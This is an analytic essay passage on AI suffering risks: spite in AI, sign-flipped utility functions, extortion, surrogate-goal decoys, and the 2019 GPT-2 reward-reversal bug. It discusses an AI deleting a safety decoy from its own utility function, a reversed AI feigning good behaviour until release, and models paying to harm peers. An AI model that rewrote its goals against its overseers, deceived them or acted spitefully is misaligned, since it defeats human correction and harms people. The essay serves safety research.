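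Removing spite could also make an AI easier to exploit. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, an AI that goes from *s* = 0.5 to *s* = 0 can no longer expect a third of the resources, because its rival can offer almost nothing. If that AI shares human values, people lose too. Macé and colleagues reply that rivals will probably not adjust their behavior much, because they may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have committed to a strategy. They also expect the changes to matter mostly for misaligned AIs, whose losses in bargaining don't hurt humans. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

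The first part of this reply has a drawback. If rivals cannot see how spiteful an AI is, it loses little when its spite is removed, but spite is then useless as a commitment device, so training is less likely to produce it by that route. The proposals aimed at relative ranking and human data avoid this problem because those routes can produce spite whether or not anyone can see the AI's preferences.

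Buhler thinks some spite may be desirable in an AI, to stop other agents from bullying it, and would sometimes rather reduce only sadism. But Buhler also worries that research on sadism could spread it by drawing attention to the ideas behind it. Since hardly any agent would create astronomical suffering out of sadism by default, discussing the possibility might make it more likely. Publicity could also reduce sadism if it persuaded people with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. Buhler suggests looking for historical data and running surveys to find out. Researchers could test part of this worry directly in language models, and Taylor proposes studying whether depictions of spiteful humans in the training data affect a model's behavior.

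### Tests on language models

A test that isolates spite or sadism would let an agent give something up to harm someone who has done nothing wrong, is not a rival and cannot retaliate. Psychologists came fairly close to this in an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadism*, in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with noise. People with several kinds of dark personality did so when it was easy, but only the sadists were willing to do a tedious counting task first.

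The nearest equivalent for language models is *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025), in which eight models chose among four options, each of which gave points to the model and to a peer. The model could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the peer had supposedly picked. In one version, the options were 5 points for the model and 7 for the peer, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. The first option gave the model the most points, but Meta's Llama-4-Maverick moved toward options that heavily penalized the peer, even at a loss to itself. In one conversation, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. Mistral-Small stayed cooperative throughout.

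These results are hard to interpret. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the second option, which takes one point from the model and six from the peer, yet Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe both models as ethically rigid. The prompts also showed each model who was leading. A model could reasonably have treated the task as a contest and lowered the peer's score to win, in which case the harm would be a means rather than the goal.

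In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models that only one of them could win a debate and that the losers would be removed from the platform. On persuasion tasks, a score for boasting, insults, inflammatory language and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18. It fell to 0.71 when a fair judge commented on each round. Because the hostility changed with the incentives, it looks more like a tactic than a goal.

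Other experiments let models give up some of their own payoff to punish unfair players. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), GPT models punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfairness at high rates almost regardless of how much it had to give up, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished anyone. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a task where a player could give up as many as 9 of its 10 points to punish, and reports that models prioritize emotion over the points they lose. By contrast, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering punished less.

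A model that pays to punish a stranger's unfairness could be vengeful, or it could be copying norm enforcement from human examples. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives some reason to suspect copying. In a repeated public goods game, people contributed less over the rounds, while Qwen 2.5 models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a pattern of play that fits the type of game and do not revise their beliefs about the other players between rounds.

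*Helping Friends, Harming Foes* tried to create hostility toward groups by training Qwen3-14B to help users who shared its assigned taste in fruit and to give evasive answers to those who did not. The evasiveness carried over weakly to politics, and only when the prompt explicitly said that the model and the user supported opposing parties. A related experiment on agreeing and disagreeing with users found no significant carryover. The project used one fairly small model and judged the political results by inspecting examples, so it is only weak evidence that such hostility does not spread easily.

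Some research methods would miss spite in an AI. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a model's altruism on a scale from 0 to 1, which cannot represent a desire for others to do worse, though a separate term can register a liking for inequality. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sorts the reasoning of AI agents into prosocial and individualistic and leaves out the competitive type, which seeks the largest lead over others. Evidence from a single game also falls far short of Taylor's standard for saying that a system has a preference, which requires the system to act on that preference across many contexts, including ones unlike its training.

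### How large is the hostile region?

A goal such as making paperclips need not involve minds at all. Specifying a hostile goal requires identifying other agents, representing what they want or feel, and counting it negatively. If it takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices to specify "what other agents want", coin flips would get them all right with a probability of 1 in 2^1000. Benevolent goals need the same concepts, so they are about equally rare. An AI with a random goal would almost certainly be indifferent.

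A system that learns from human behavior starts much closer to hostility. To predict what people write, a language model needs some representation of their wishes and pains, and people write a great deal about grudges and revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* suggests that models learn *personas*, bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the training data. Training that strengthens one malicious trait could then strengthen others, so malice would not require a long series of separate accidents. Kind traits could spread in the same way, and developers deliberately encourage them. The Center would rather have a misaligned AI be indifferent than malicious, and now gives more attention to how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise.

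Macé and colleagues think that a general desire to impose large costs on everyone is rare in people, while a desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. An AI that picked up hostility from human data would therefore be more likely to be vengeful or hostile to some group than to pursue −V, the extreme case of a hostile goal. How much harm it did would depend on whom it regarded as an enemy. *David Althaus's Shortform* points out that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer, which can mean most of humanity.

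Hostility can also matter when it is only a minor goal of an AI. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds. At that rate, an AI that spent one billionth of one star's resources on revenge could keep 10^16 victims, more than a million times the present human population.

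## A perfect copy of human values with its sign reversed

An AI could also come to pursue −V, the extreme case of a hostile goal, without learning cruelty from people. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky imagines an early AI that contains an exact description of human values, V. A cosmic ray flips the bit in the computer's memory that stores the sign in front of V. The AI keeps all its knowledge and skill but now works toward whatever people would most want to prevent.

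Tomasik's near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering calls this scenario SignFlip. If the AI took control, the result would by definition be the worst possible future for every galaxy it could reach. Tomasik offers SignFlip as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory, for instance, would prevent cosmic rays from flipping the sign. Tomasik is a little more worried about human error, and remembers solving physics problems in college correctly except for a minus sign. Developers could guard against such mistakes with sanity checks, or by having independent teams each specify the utility function.

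Tomasik also gives a real example from 2016, in which the error was in written instructions instead of a utility function. John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email that looked like a security warning from Google. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password immediately. The email came from hackers, who then got into the account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either a correct reply or gibberish would have prevented the break-in.

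### Why accurate values make a reversal worse

In the N + 10W example, each perfectly happy mind adds 11 points to V, and each mind in agony subtracts 9. A reversed AI that knows exactly what agony is will fill its space with a billion such minds, for a total of −9 billion. If its idea of welfare is only rough, the minds it believes to be in agony might actually have a welfare of −0.3. Each would then subtract only 2 points, for a total of −2 billion. If its idea of welfare is so poor that it confuses misery with frowning, it may cover the planets with frowning statues, which don't change V.

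Without the reversal, the AI with the exact definition would have produced the best of the three futures. Progress in teaching an AI what people value therefore makes success better and a sign flip worse.

The same applies to what V includes. Suppose an activist persuades people that insects matter morally, and developers build this concern into an AI. The AI protects insects if it works, but if its sign flips, it creates astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches. It would have had no reason to do this if V had ignored insects. Tomasik concludes that if SignFlip were going to happen, people with unusual moral views would do best not to promote them.

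### What an extortionist could threaten

An AI can put people at risk of the worst outcomes even when the sign of its goal is correct, because other agents may threaten it. An extortionist gets the most by threatening what the victim most wants to avoid, which for an AI that maximizes V is the minimum of V.

Suppose the AI expects to fill a region of space with a billion happy minds, which it values at 11 billion. It would lose 11 billion if a rival turned the region into paperclips and 20 billion if the rival filled it with agony. If the rival threatens one of these and the AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will follow through, the AI would give up as much as 1.1 billion to prevent the paperclips or 2 billion to prevent the agony. Even a paperclip maximizer could threaten agony, but the agony would follow only if the AI refused and the rival carried out the threat.

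The rival has to know V to make the worst threat, and it could learn V by inspecting or simulating an AI that stores it. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that an AI that infers human preferences from behavior has the same weakness, since a rival could threaten whatever violates those preferences most effectively. An extortionist has much less leverage over an AI that cares only about running a power station.

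Yudkowsky later returned to both dangers in fiction. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* announces a list of safety principles devised by dath ilan, an invented civilization, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces it. Dath ilan's engineers would never give their true utility function to an AI they had to build in a hurry, since a sign flip or successful blackmail could then lead to the worst possible outcome under that function. They also plan to protect the AI against cosmic rays and stop it from modeling the minds of possible blackmailers, but they assume either protection could fail.

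### Where the minimum of V lies

How bad −V is depends on what V ranks lowest. Tomasik compares three simple moral theories. Classical utilitarianism counts happiness minus suffering, negative utilitarianism counts only the reduction of suffering, and what Tomasik calls "positive utilitarianism" counts only happiness.

| What V counts | What the AI builds | What it builds with the sign reversed |
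|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering | a billion happy minds | a billion minds in agony |
| Suffering reduction alone | no suffering minds, and possibly no minds | a billion minds in agony |
| Happiness alone | a billion happy minds | no happy minds, so probably an empty universe |

Classical and negative utilitarianism have the same worst outcome, so a negative utilitarian who fears SignFlip gains nothing by giving an AI classical utilitarian values. Only an AI that values happiness and ignores suffering would avoid that outcome if its goal were reversed. Tomasik jokingly suggests this may be the only good argument for strict positive utilitarianism. Even then, the reversed AI could cause suffering as a side effect, as a paperclip maximizer could, so the universe might not be quite empty. And if the AI worked as intended, it would accept any amount of agony in exchange for slightly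 more happiness, which hardly anyone wants.

Limiting the range of V doesn't help by itself. The dath ilan list recommends that an AI's utilities run only from 0 to 1, but if the developers just shrink V to fit this range, agony still gets the lowest score and a reversed AI still chooses it. V has to be flat at the bottom, so that everything worse than extinction gets the same score as extinction. A reversed AI then has no reason to prefer agony to killing everyone. Baumann mentions a similar proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who suggested cutting off the utility function at a certain level to limit the size of threats.

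### The one-in-a-million calculation

A person who cares about suffering would naturally want a powerful AI to care about it too. Tomasik gives a simple calculation in which this does more harm than good. Measure suffering as a share of the most that anyone could create in the reachable universe, and suppose that the future will contain a millionth of that amount by default. An AI that minimizes suffering can reduce it from one millionth to zero, while a reversed AI raises it to 1. If *p* is the probability of a sign flip, the expected suffering with such an AI is

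*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The AI is therefore worse than the default whenever *p* is greater than one in a million.

| Chance of a sign flip | Expected suffering | Compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00000001 | 100 times less |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | the same |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.000033 | 33 times more |

The threshold is so low because suffering is already rare compared with what is possible, which leaves far more room to increase it than to reduce it. Someone who wants more of something rare has much more to gain than to lose. For example, if the default future contains almost no paperclips, a paperclip enthusiast whose AI ends up minimizing them loses almost nothing.

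The same holds for happiness, so the threshold depends heavily on moral views. Suppose the default future is worth roughly zero, a working AI creates the best possible future and a reversed one creates the worst. Someone who thinks the best future is as good as the worst is bad should accept any chance of a sign flip below 50 percent. If the worst future is 100 times as bad as the best is good, the threshold is about 1 percent. For someone who gives happiness no weight, the threshold is one in a million.

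It also depends on three guesses about the future. Let *d* be the share of possible suffering that the default future contains, *r* the fraction of it that a working AI would prevent, and *f* the share of possible suffering that a reversed AI would actually create. When *d* is small, the threshold is approximately

*r* × *d* ÷ *f*.

Tomasik's version has *r* = 1, *d* = one millionth and *f* = 1. If the working AI prevents only half of the suffering and the reversed one reaches 1 percent of the maximum, the threshold rises to 1 in 20,000. The value of *d* is even less certain, and Tomasik chose a millionth only for illustration. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that creates a tenth of all possible suffering would bring *d* to about 1 in 10,000. If a working AI could prevent that war, the higher *d* alone would raise the threshold a hundredfold.

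The calculation also assumes that leaving concern for suffering out of an AI removes the danger. But agony is bad by most human values, so an AI that had learned those values would create agony if they were reversed, even if nobody had emphasized suffering. Leaving out a concern makes a clear difference only if the AI wouldn't learn it anyway, as with concern for the welfare of insects.

Tomasik has no settled view on whether this makes concern for suffering harmful overall. He suggests that such concern is quite positive among people who can research these problems, but he is less sure about trying to write it into an AI.

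Estimates of *p* vary widely. In the online discussion *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant considered an AI that learns from scratch on a reversed objective, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem at less than one in a million. The participant expected that the AI would most likely fail to learn at all, as had happened many times when they made the same mistake themselves. If it did learn, it would misbehave long before it was able to hide its goal, and the developers would turn it off. This argument led another participant to lower their estimate from around 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000. Others still worried that an AI might learn faster than expected, or that its developers might be negligent or caught up in an arms race.

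The first participant accepted that a sign flip would be more dangerous if developers inserted a goal into an AI that already knew a great deal, but doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Today's language models are built in a partly similar way. Developers first train them to predict text, which gives them broad knowledge, and only later use rewards to shape their behavior. In 2019, a bug reversed the reward of OpenAI's GPT-2 during this later stage. The argument that a reversed AI would be too ignorant to do harm is therefore weaker for these models, although developers can still test them before release.

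### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

Worrying about something as unlikely as a sign flip can look like falling for a *Pascal's mugging*. In the version in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, a stranger asks Pascal for 100 dollars and promises to return an infinite amount of money tomorrow. If Pascal gives the promise any chance of being true, paying has the higher expected value, yet handing over the money seems absurd. One response is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero, although any cutoff seems arbitrary. Someone whose cutoff is above the probability of a sign flip can ignore that risk, and giving an AI concern for suffering then looks like it has no downside.

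In the *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* discussion, the participant with the lowest estimate said they chose "one in a million" partly because they were reluctant to use smaller numbers. They would give the same odds to a mugger's claim to be God, and still wouldn't pay. Another participant replied that they based their own estimate on a major company having already made this kind of mistake with an important system, and that extra care might reduce the chance by a factor of only ten or so. A third pointed out that people refuse muggers partly because paying encourages more threats, which is no reason to ignore a software bug.

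SignFlip also differs from the mugging in that nobody can raise the stakes just by claiming they are higher. The harm depends on how many minds the AI's resources can support, which is enormous but finite. People also have evidence about sign errors, because programmers often make them, but they have none about how often such an error would survive testing in an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Most of the disagreement is about that.

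The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that suffering risks as a whole are too likely to ignore, because many routes lead to them. Ten independent routes, each with a one in a thousand chance, would add up to almost 1 percent. But this doesn't make any particular route more likely, so it is a reason to study suffering risks in general rather than sign flips in particular.

The charge matters less if the precautions take little effort. One participant in the bug discussion thought that an extra hour or so of reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's mistake, and a company has reason to do that anyway, to avoid wasting a training run. The participant with the lowest estimate doubted that campaigning about the danger would be harmless. It might convince machine learning researchers that people who worry about AI risk are crazy, which could outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1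 in 30,000.

### Adding a decoy

Developers could also try to make a sign flip less harmful. Yudkowsky considers giving the AI the utility function U = V + W, where W is a decoy term (not the total welfare of the earlier example). Under W, the worst thing that can happen is that a certain meaningless string of characters appears on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

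Suppose the AI can make either a billion minds or a billion sheets of this paper, and W subtracts 100 points for each sheet. With the correct sign, the AI builds happy minds and makes no sheets. After a reversal, it gains 9 points for each mind in agony and 100 for each sheet, so it makes only sheets. The penalty has to apply to every sheet, because if the first one triggered the whole penalty, a reversed AI would make one sheet and use its remaining resources to create agony.

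Yudkowsky thinks this plan would fail, because an AI that can modify itself or design a successor would delete W. Nobody would make the sheets if U did not mention them, so removing W is the AI's best way to prevent them. Suppose the chance of a sign flip is one in a million. With W in place, a flip leads to a billion sheets, an expected loss of 100,000 points by the AI's current standards. Without W, a flip leads to a billion minds in agony, but the expected loss by the same standards is only 9,000 points. The AI therefore deletes W and maximizes V alone, which leaves people unprotected if the sign of V flips.

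In Yudkowsky's terms, U is not *reflectively consistent*, because an agent with this utility function would choose to change it. Baumann doesn't consider this insurmountable, since the developers could make the AI care about keeping its utility function as it is. But Baumann admits that nobody knows how to do this well, and that there may be good reasons for an AI to change its goals later.

Yudkowsky also suggests amending the patch so that W penalizes something that people don't care about but that would happen naturally at least once in the history of the universe, such as the formation of an unusual crystal. Deleting W would then no longer solve the AI's problem, because such crystals would still form and its successor would not prevent them.

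On the figures above, one natural crystal is not enough to make the AI keep W. If each crystal subtracts 100 points, the AI loses 100 points by letting it form but avoids an expected loss of 91,000 by deleting W. With 10,000 natural crystals, letting them form would lose a million points, so the AI keeps W. It still has little reason to neglect people, since a million points is less than 0.01 percent of the 11 billion it can gain by creating happy minds. A reversed AI could make a billion crystals and would prefer them to agony. The plan can therefore work with these numbers, unless the AI finds another way out, such as building a simple machine that prevents the crystals and then deleting W anyway.

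Neither version helps if the error reverses only V. The AI then maximizes −V + W, so it avoids making sheets or crystals but fills the universe with agony. This could happen if V and W were separate pieces of software, for example if the AI learned V from human ratings and a programmer wrote W by hand.

Armstrong has proposed utility functions that lead to good outcomes whether an AI maximizes or minimizes them. In the version Baumann quotes, one excellent outcome scores 1, another excellent outcome scores −1, and everything else scores 0. But an AI with this function is indifferent between a mild disappointment and universal agony, since both score 0. A more practical version keeps the full ranking of outcomes. Let G rate every world from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), and let X be +1 if a certain lamp is on and −1 if it is off. An AI that maximizes X × G turns the lamp on and creates the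 best world. If the sign is flipped, the AI minimizes X × G, so it turns the lamp off and creates the same world.

This protects against a reversal of the whole product, but not against every confusion of good and bad. If someone reads the rating scale backwards, so that G becomes 1 − G, the AI turns the lamp on and creates the worst world. The lamp also adds a danger of its own, because if it breaks and stays off, even an AI with no software error will try to make G as low as possible.

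### Decoys against extortion

A decoy may be more useful against threats, because an extortionist could threaten the decoy instead of people. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this use in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann published it in 2017 under the name *surrogate goals*, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

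Baumann describes Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She somehow makes herself care just as strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, nobody dies. She may still lose her money, so this surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, but it removes the worst result.

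For this to work, Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. Making a sphere also has to be about as easy for him as killing her. If it is harder, he may keep threatening her life, and if it is easier, he may threaten her more often. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, also by Baumann, adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

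Baumann has a second answer to the worry that an AI would delete its decoy. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* chooses the best overall policy for responding to situations, instead of choosing the best action in each situation as it arises. If taking threats against spheres seriously is part of the best policy for protecting people, the agent will do so without changing its utility function, so there is no decoy term to delete. But this helps only against extortion, because the agent's utility function is still V and a sign flip still turns it into −V.

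Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person or business an AI agent represents, for example by promising to spend 100 dollars on negative advertising unless the business leaves a market. In a second version of each scenario, the other side threatens to burn the same amount of money, which harms only the person burning it. The agent should give in to both threats equally often.

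Explaining this to the model in a prompt worked poorly, but two other methods did much better. The first was to fine-tune the model to answer the harmless threat as it had answered the harmful one. The second used three separate prompts to have a model detect a money-burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version. The last prompt left out the original threat, so the model could not reason that burning money would do no real harm.

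Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the agents had started to worry about burning money when nobody was threatening them. The three-step method changed their choices in such situations by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. However, the models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, were several generations older than today's and could only give in or refuse. They did not have to convince an opponent that their concern was real. They also could not rewrite their own goals, so the experiments did not test Yudkowsky's objection.

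### Leaving fates worse than death out of the AI

Yudkowsky prefers a more basic solution: keep early AI systems from representing the worst outcomes at all. Such an AI would carry out a limited task and avoid any side effects that its operators had not approved. If its sign flipped, it might try to cause as many side effects as possible and kill everyone in the process, but it would have no description of agony to aim for. This solution also works in the case where the decoy fails, because no part of the utility function that an error could reverse identifies a fate worse than death.

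Yudkowsky calls this principle separation from hyperexistential risk. He does not think developers can achieve the same separation from ordinary extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close in design to one that would destroy it. In the same way, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. But outcomes worse than extinction require an AI to pick out a small and specific set of futures. Yudkowsky thinks designers can stay far away from these futures and should, even if the chance of reaching them is tiny.

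This means early systems should not try to learn the whole of human values, because the information needed to identify the best outcomes by V is also enough to identify the worst. An AI could still learn from examples that people have labeled, as long as they give death and everything worse the same "bad" label. Killing everyone would then satisfy a reversed AI's goal just as fully as torturing them. Yudkowsky warns that such a system might still work out V some other way. It might, for instance, learn degrees of badness from the examples even though the labels don't distinguish them.

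Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised two objections. One is that an AI that treats death and everything worse as equally bad won't help when people must choose between death and something worse. It would have no reason to prefer extinction to endless torment, or to grant a severely ill patient's plea to die. The other is that values are mostly comparative. To learn that people value being free of pain, an AI has to compare this with being in pain, so it is hard to see how it could learn what people want without also learning what they dread.

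The largest drawback is losing the good that a more ambitious AI might have done. In the N + 10W example, a one-in-a-million chance of falling from the best future to the worst is an expected loss of 20,000 points. By the standards of V, removing that risk is worth giving up only about 1,800 of the billion happy minds. Someone who gives suffering much more weight, or thinks a sign flip much more likely, would give up more. Yudkowsky's rule covers only early systems, so much of the good may only be delayed, provided that people survive to build a better AI later.

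Most developers are doing the opposite and trying to give AIs good values. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MIRI's Max Harms proposes an AI that has no values of its own and defers entirely to its operators, a strategy no AI company is pursuing. If that AI were a language model, it might still lack the separation Yudkowsky wants, because it would have learned about human suffering from its training text.

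## The 2019 bug that reversed GPT-2's reward

In 2019, a team at OpenAI was training the language model GPT-2 to write cheerful prose when a coding mistake caused an actual sign flip in the reward. The model learned to write the kind of text the team had told its human raters to reject. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in one paragraph near the end. GPT-2 was far too weak to be dangerous, but we can use the incident to work out how a system can keep its skills while its goal is reversed, which the cosmic-ray example assumes.

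### How the training worked

GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The team gave it short excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Labelers hired through Scale AI chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of the same excerpt.

Training needs millions of scores, more than people can supply, so the team trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the labelers' choices. It gave each continuation a score, r, which was higher for text that labelers would probably prefer. GPT-2 then wrote about 2 million practice continuations, and the training program kept adjusting GPT-2 to make high-scoring text more likely. Labelers preferred the trained GPT-2's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time, even though the reward model was based on only 5,000 human comparisons.

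A high score doesn't guarantee readable text. When Ziegler and colleagues let a model pursue an automatic sentiment score with no other constraint, it wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily". They prevented this by subtracting a penalty for straying from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation 100 times as likely, the penalty is β × log 100, or about 4.6β. The average of log(π/ρ) over everything the model in training writes is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

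### Why the reversed model stayed fluent

The model that earns the highest average R gives each continuation a probability proportional to

ρ × exp(r/β).

To see why, let Z be the sum of these values over all continuations, and let π\* be the values divided by Z, so that they add up to 1. The average of R then equals β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

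Training therefore multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation by a factor that depends on the continuation's score. Gibberish stays extremely rare because the original model almost never produces it.

If r changes sign and the penalty keeps working, the best policy becomes proportional to ρ × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability from high-scoring text to low-scoring text. Gibberish is still extremely rare, so the model writes the kind of fluent text that labelers like least.

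If all of R changes sign, the penalty turns into a bonus for moving away from the original model. The model then scores highest by always writing the one continuation that maximizes −r − β log ρ. Suppose the original model gives each token of ordinary prose a probability of about 1 in 20, and each token of a random string 1 in a million. With β = 0.5, the bonus is about 36 for 24 tokens of ordinary prose and about 166 for 24 random tokens. The team scaled r so that scores for the original model's text had a standard deviation of 1. Differences of a few points in r are too small to offset that gap of 130, so the model writes gibberish.

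The table compares these cases for an invented example where β = 0.5 and the original model nearly always writes one of three continuations.

| Continuation | Score r | Original model | Trained as intended | r reversed, penalty working | All of R reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 70% | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| Neutral | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| Explicit | −2 | 5% | 0.02% | 89% | 0% |
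| Random tokens | 0 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 100% |

The 89 percent is 2.73 out of a total of 3.07. Multiplying 0.05 by exp(4) gives the 2.73, and the same calculation gives 0.09 for the cheerful continuation and 0.25 for the neutral one.

Ziegler and colleagues write that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This could sound like the last column of the table, yet their model wrote natural language. The description makes sense if the penalty changed sign twice, once on its own and once along with the whole reward:

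−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The two errors canceled out for the penalty, leaving only r reversed. On this reading, reversing the whole reward without the second error would have produced an obviously useless model.

Yudkowsky's decoy fails if an error reverses V but not the decoy term. The GPT-2 bug reversed the part of the reward that came from human judgments, while the part that programmers had written by hand worked as usual. A decoy written by hand would not have protected against an error like this.

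### What the labelers had ranked lowest

The team wanted happy text, but the labelers also had instructions to treat any sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuation as strongly negative and not to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The reward model learned that explicit text was worse than sad text, and the reversed GPT-2 soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Without that rule, the same bug would probably have produced gloomy stories.

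The rule was a sensible precaution, but like the concern for insects in Tomasik's example, it determined what happened when the sign was wrong.

The rule may also have been the clearest part of what the reward model learned, because explicit content is easier to recognize than the happiest of four passages. Two labelers picked the same passage as happiest only 38 percent of the time, when random choices would match 25 percent of the time.

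Labelers never had to rank the bad options against each other, since they only picked the best of four. The reward model could still work out an order. If three continuations are explicit and the fourth is miserable, a labeler who follows the instructions picks the miserable one, and the reward model learns that misery is better than explicit content. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's worry that a system might learn degrees of badness from labels that don't record them. (An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which recorded degrees of badness directly.)

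The penalty for straying from the original model still allowed this large a change. In the published sentiment runs, the team adjusted β to keep the KL divergence at about 10. If a model writes only one kind of text but otherwise keeps the original's proportions within that kind, its divergence from the original is log N, where N is the average number of attempts the original needs to produce such text once. Since log 22,000 is about 10, a model could stay within this limit while writing only a kind of text that the original produced once in 22,000 attempts. The penalty keeps a model close to natural language, which includes a great deal of text that nobody wants a model to write.

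### Why nobody stopped the run

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training ended. Ziegler and colleagues suggest copying the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets a worker who sees a fault stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, any labeler could have halted the training.

For some tasks, labelers kept judging new text while the model trained. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives a typical delay of about 30 minutes between the model writing a sample and the team receiving the judgment. Labelers could therefore see a problem long before the researchers woke up, but they could only choose among the samples they were shown.

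In a reversed run, the labelers' choices could even make the output worse. With this method, the team retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, using the labelers' new judgments. As labelers rejected explicit text, retraining would make the reward model more accurate about what they disliked, and the reversed reward would steer GPT-2 more accurately toward writing it.

An automatic alarm could have done the same job as the cord. In runs with continuous labeling, the team mixed samples from the original model with samples from the model in training to measure how often labelers preferred the new one. This figure rises above 50 percent in a working run and falls toward zero in a reversed one. A program that stopped training when the figure fell far below 50 percent would have caught the bug even while the team was asleep. The reward that the faulty code was maximizing would have been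 a poor warning sign, because it rises in both working and reversed runs.

In 2022, researchers who develop drug-discovery software reported that they had deliberately reversed the part of their model's objective that penalized toxicity. Within hours, the model proposed a large number of very toxic compounds. They did this to show how people could misuse such software, so the result is evidence that a reversed objective can work well, but not that accidental reversals are common.

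### What the bug implies for advanced AI

In 2020, a forum user called Anirandis asked whether the GPT-2 bug meant that outcomes worse than extinction were a realistic danger. They had previously thought such outcomes would require a kind of negative miracle. In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the risk below one in a million, and another participant arrived at about 1 in 30,000.

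These figures are estimates of different probabilities. Shah assumed that a reversal had already happened, in an AI that began its training knowing nothing, and estimated the chance that the AI would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The other participant estimated the overall chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how often reversals happen. If there is a one in three chance that somebody eventually reverses the reward of a very capable AI, an overall risk of 1 in 30,000 implies a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a reversal ends in catastrophe, which is at least a hundred times Shah's estimate.

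Shah expected the mistake to happen again, but without much effect on the world. It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. Shah's own sign errors had only produced systems that failed to learn. Developers who fix bugs like that have little reason to write publicly about them, so the GPT-2 incident may be well known because it was unusual.

Shah's argument relied on developers catching a reversed AI while it was still weak. Anirandis later asked whether such an AI might pretend to be well behaved until its developers released it. Shah thought this unlikely because the AI would need time to learn how to deceive people and would give itself away before then.

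The GPT-2 incident gives this argument mixed support. Anyone who read the output could see that something was wrong. But GPT-2 had learned to write before the reward training started, and the reversal only changed what it wrote, so it never went through the incompetent stage that Shah expected. GPT-2 couldn't have planned a deception, but a model that had learned to deceive people in earlier training would still have that skill when the reversed training began.

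Some participants thought GPT-2 had little bearing on the question. One argued that a reversed goal produces the worst outcome only if almost everything else about the AI works perfectly, and that GPT-2's output was nowhere near maximally bad. Ziegler and colleagues call it "maximally bad output", but it was maximally bad only by the standard of the reward model, which scored a few lines of prose for mood and decency. Reversing that standard produces offensive text. There was no reversed copy of V, which would have produced agony.

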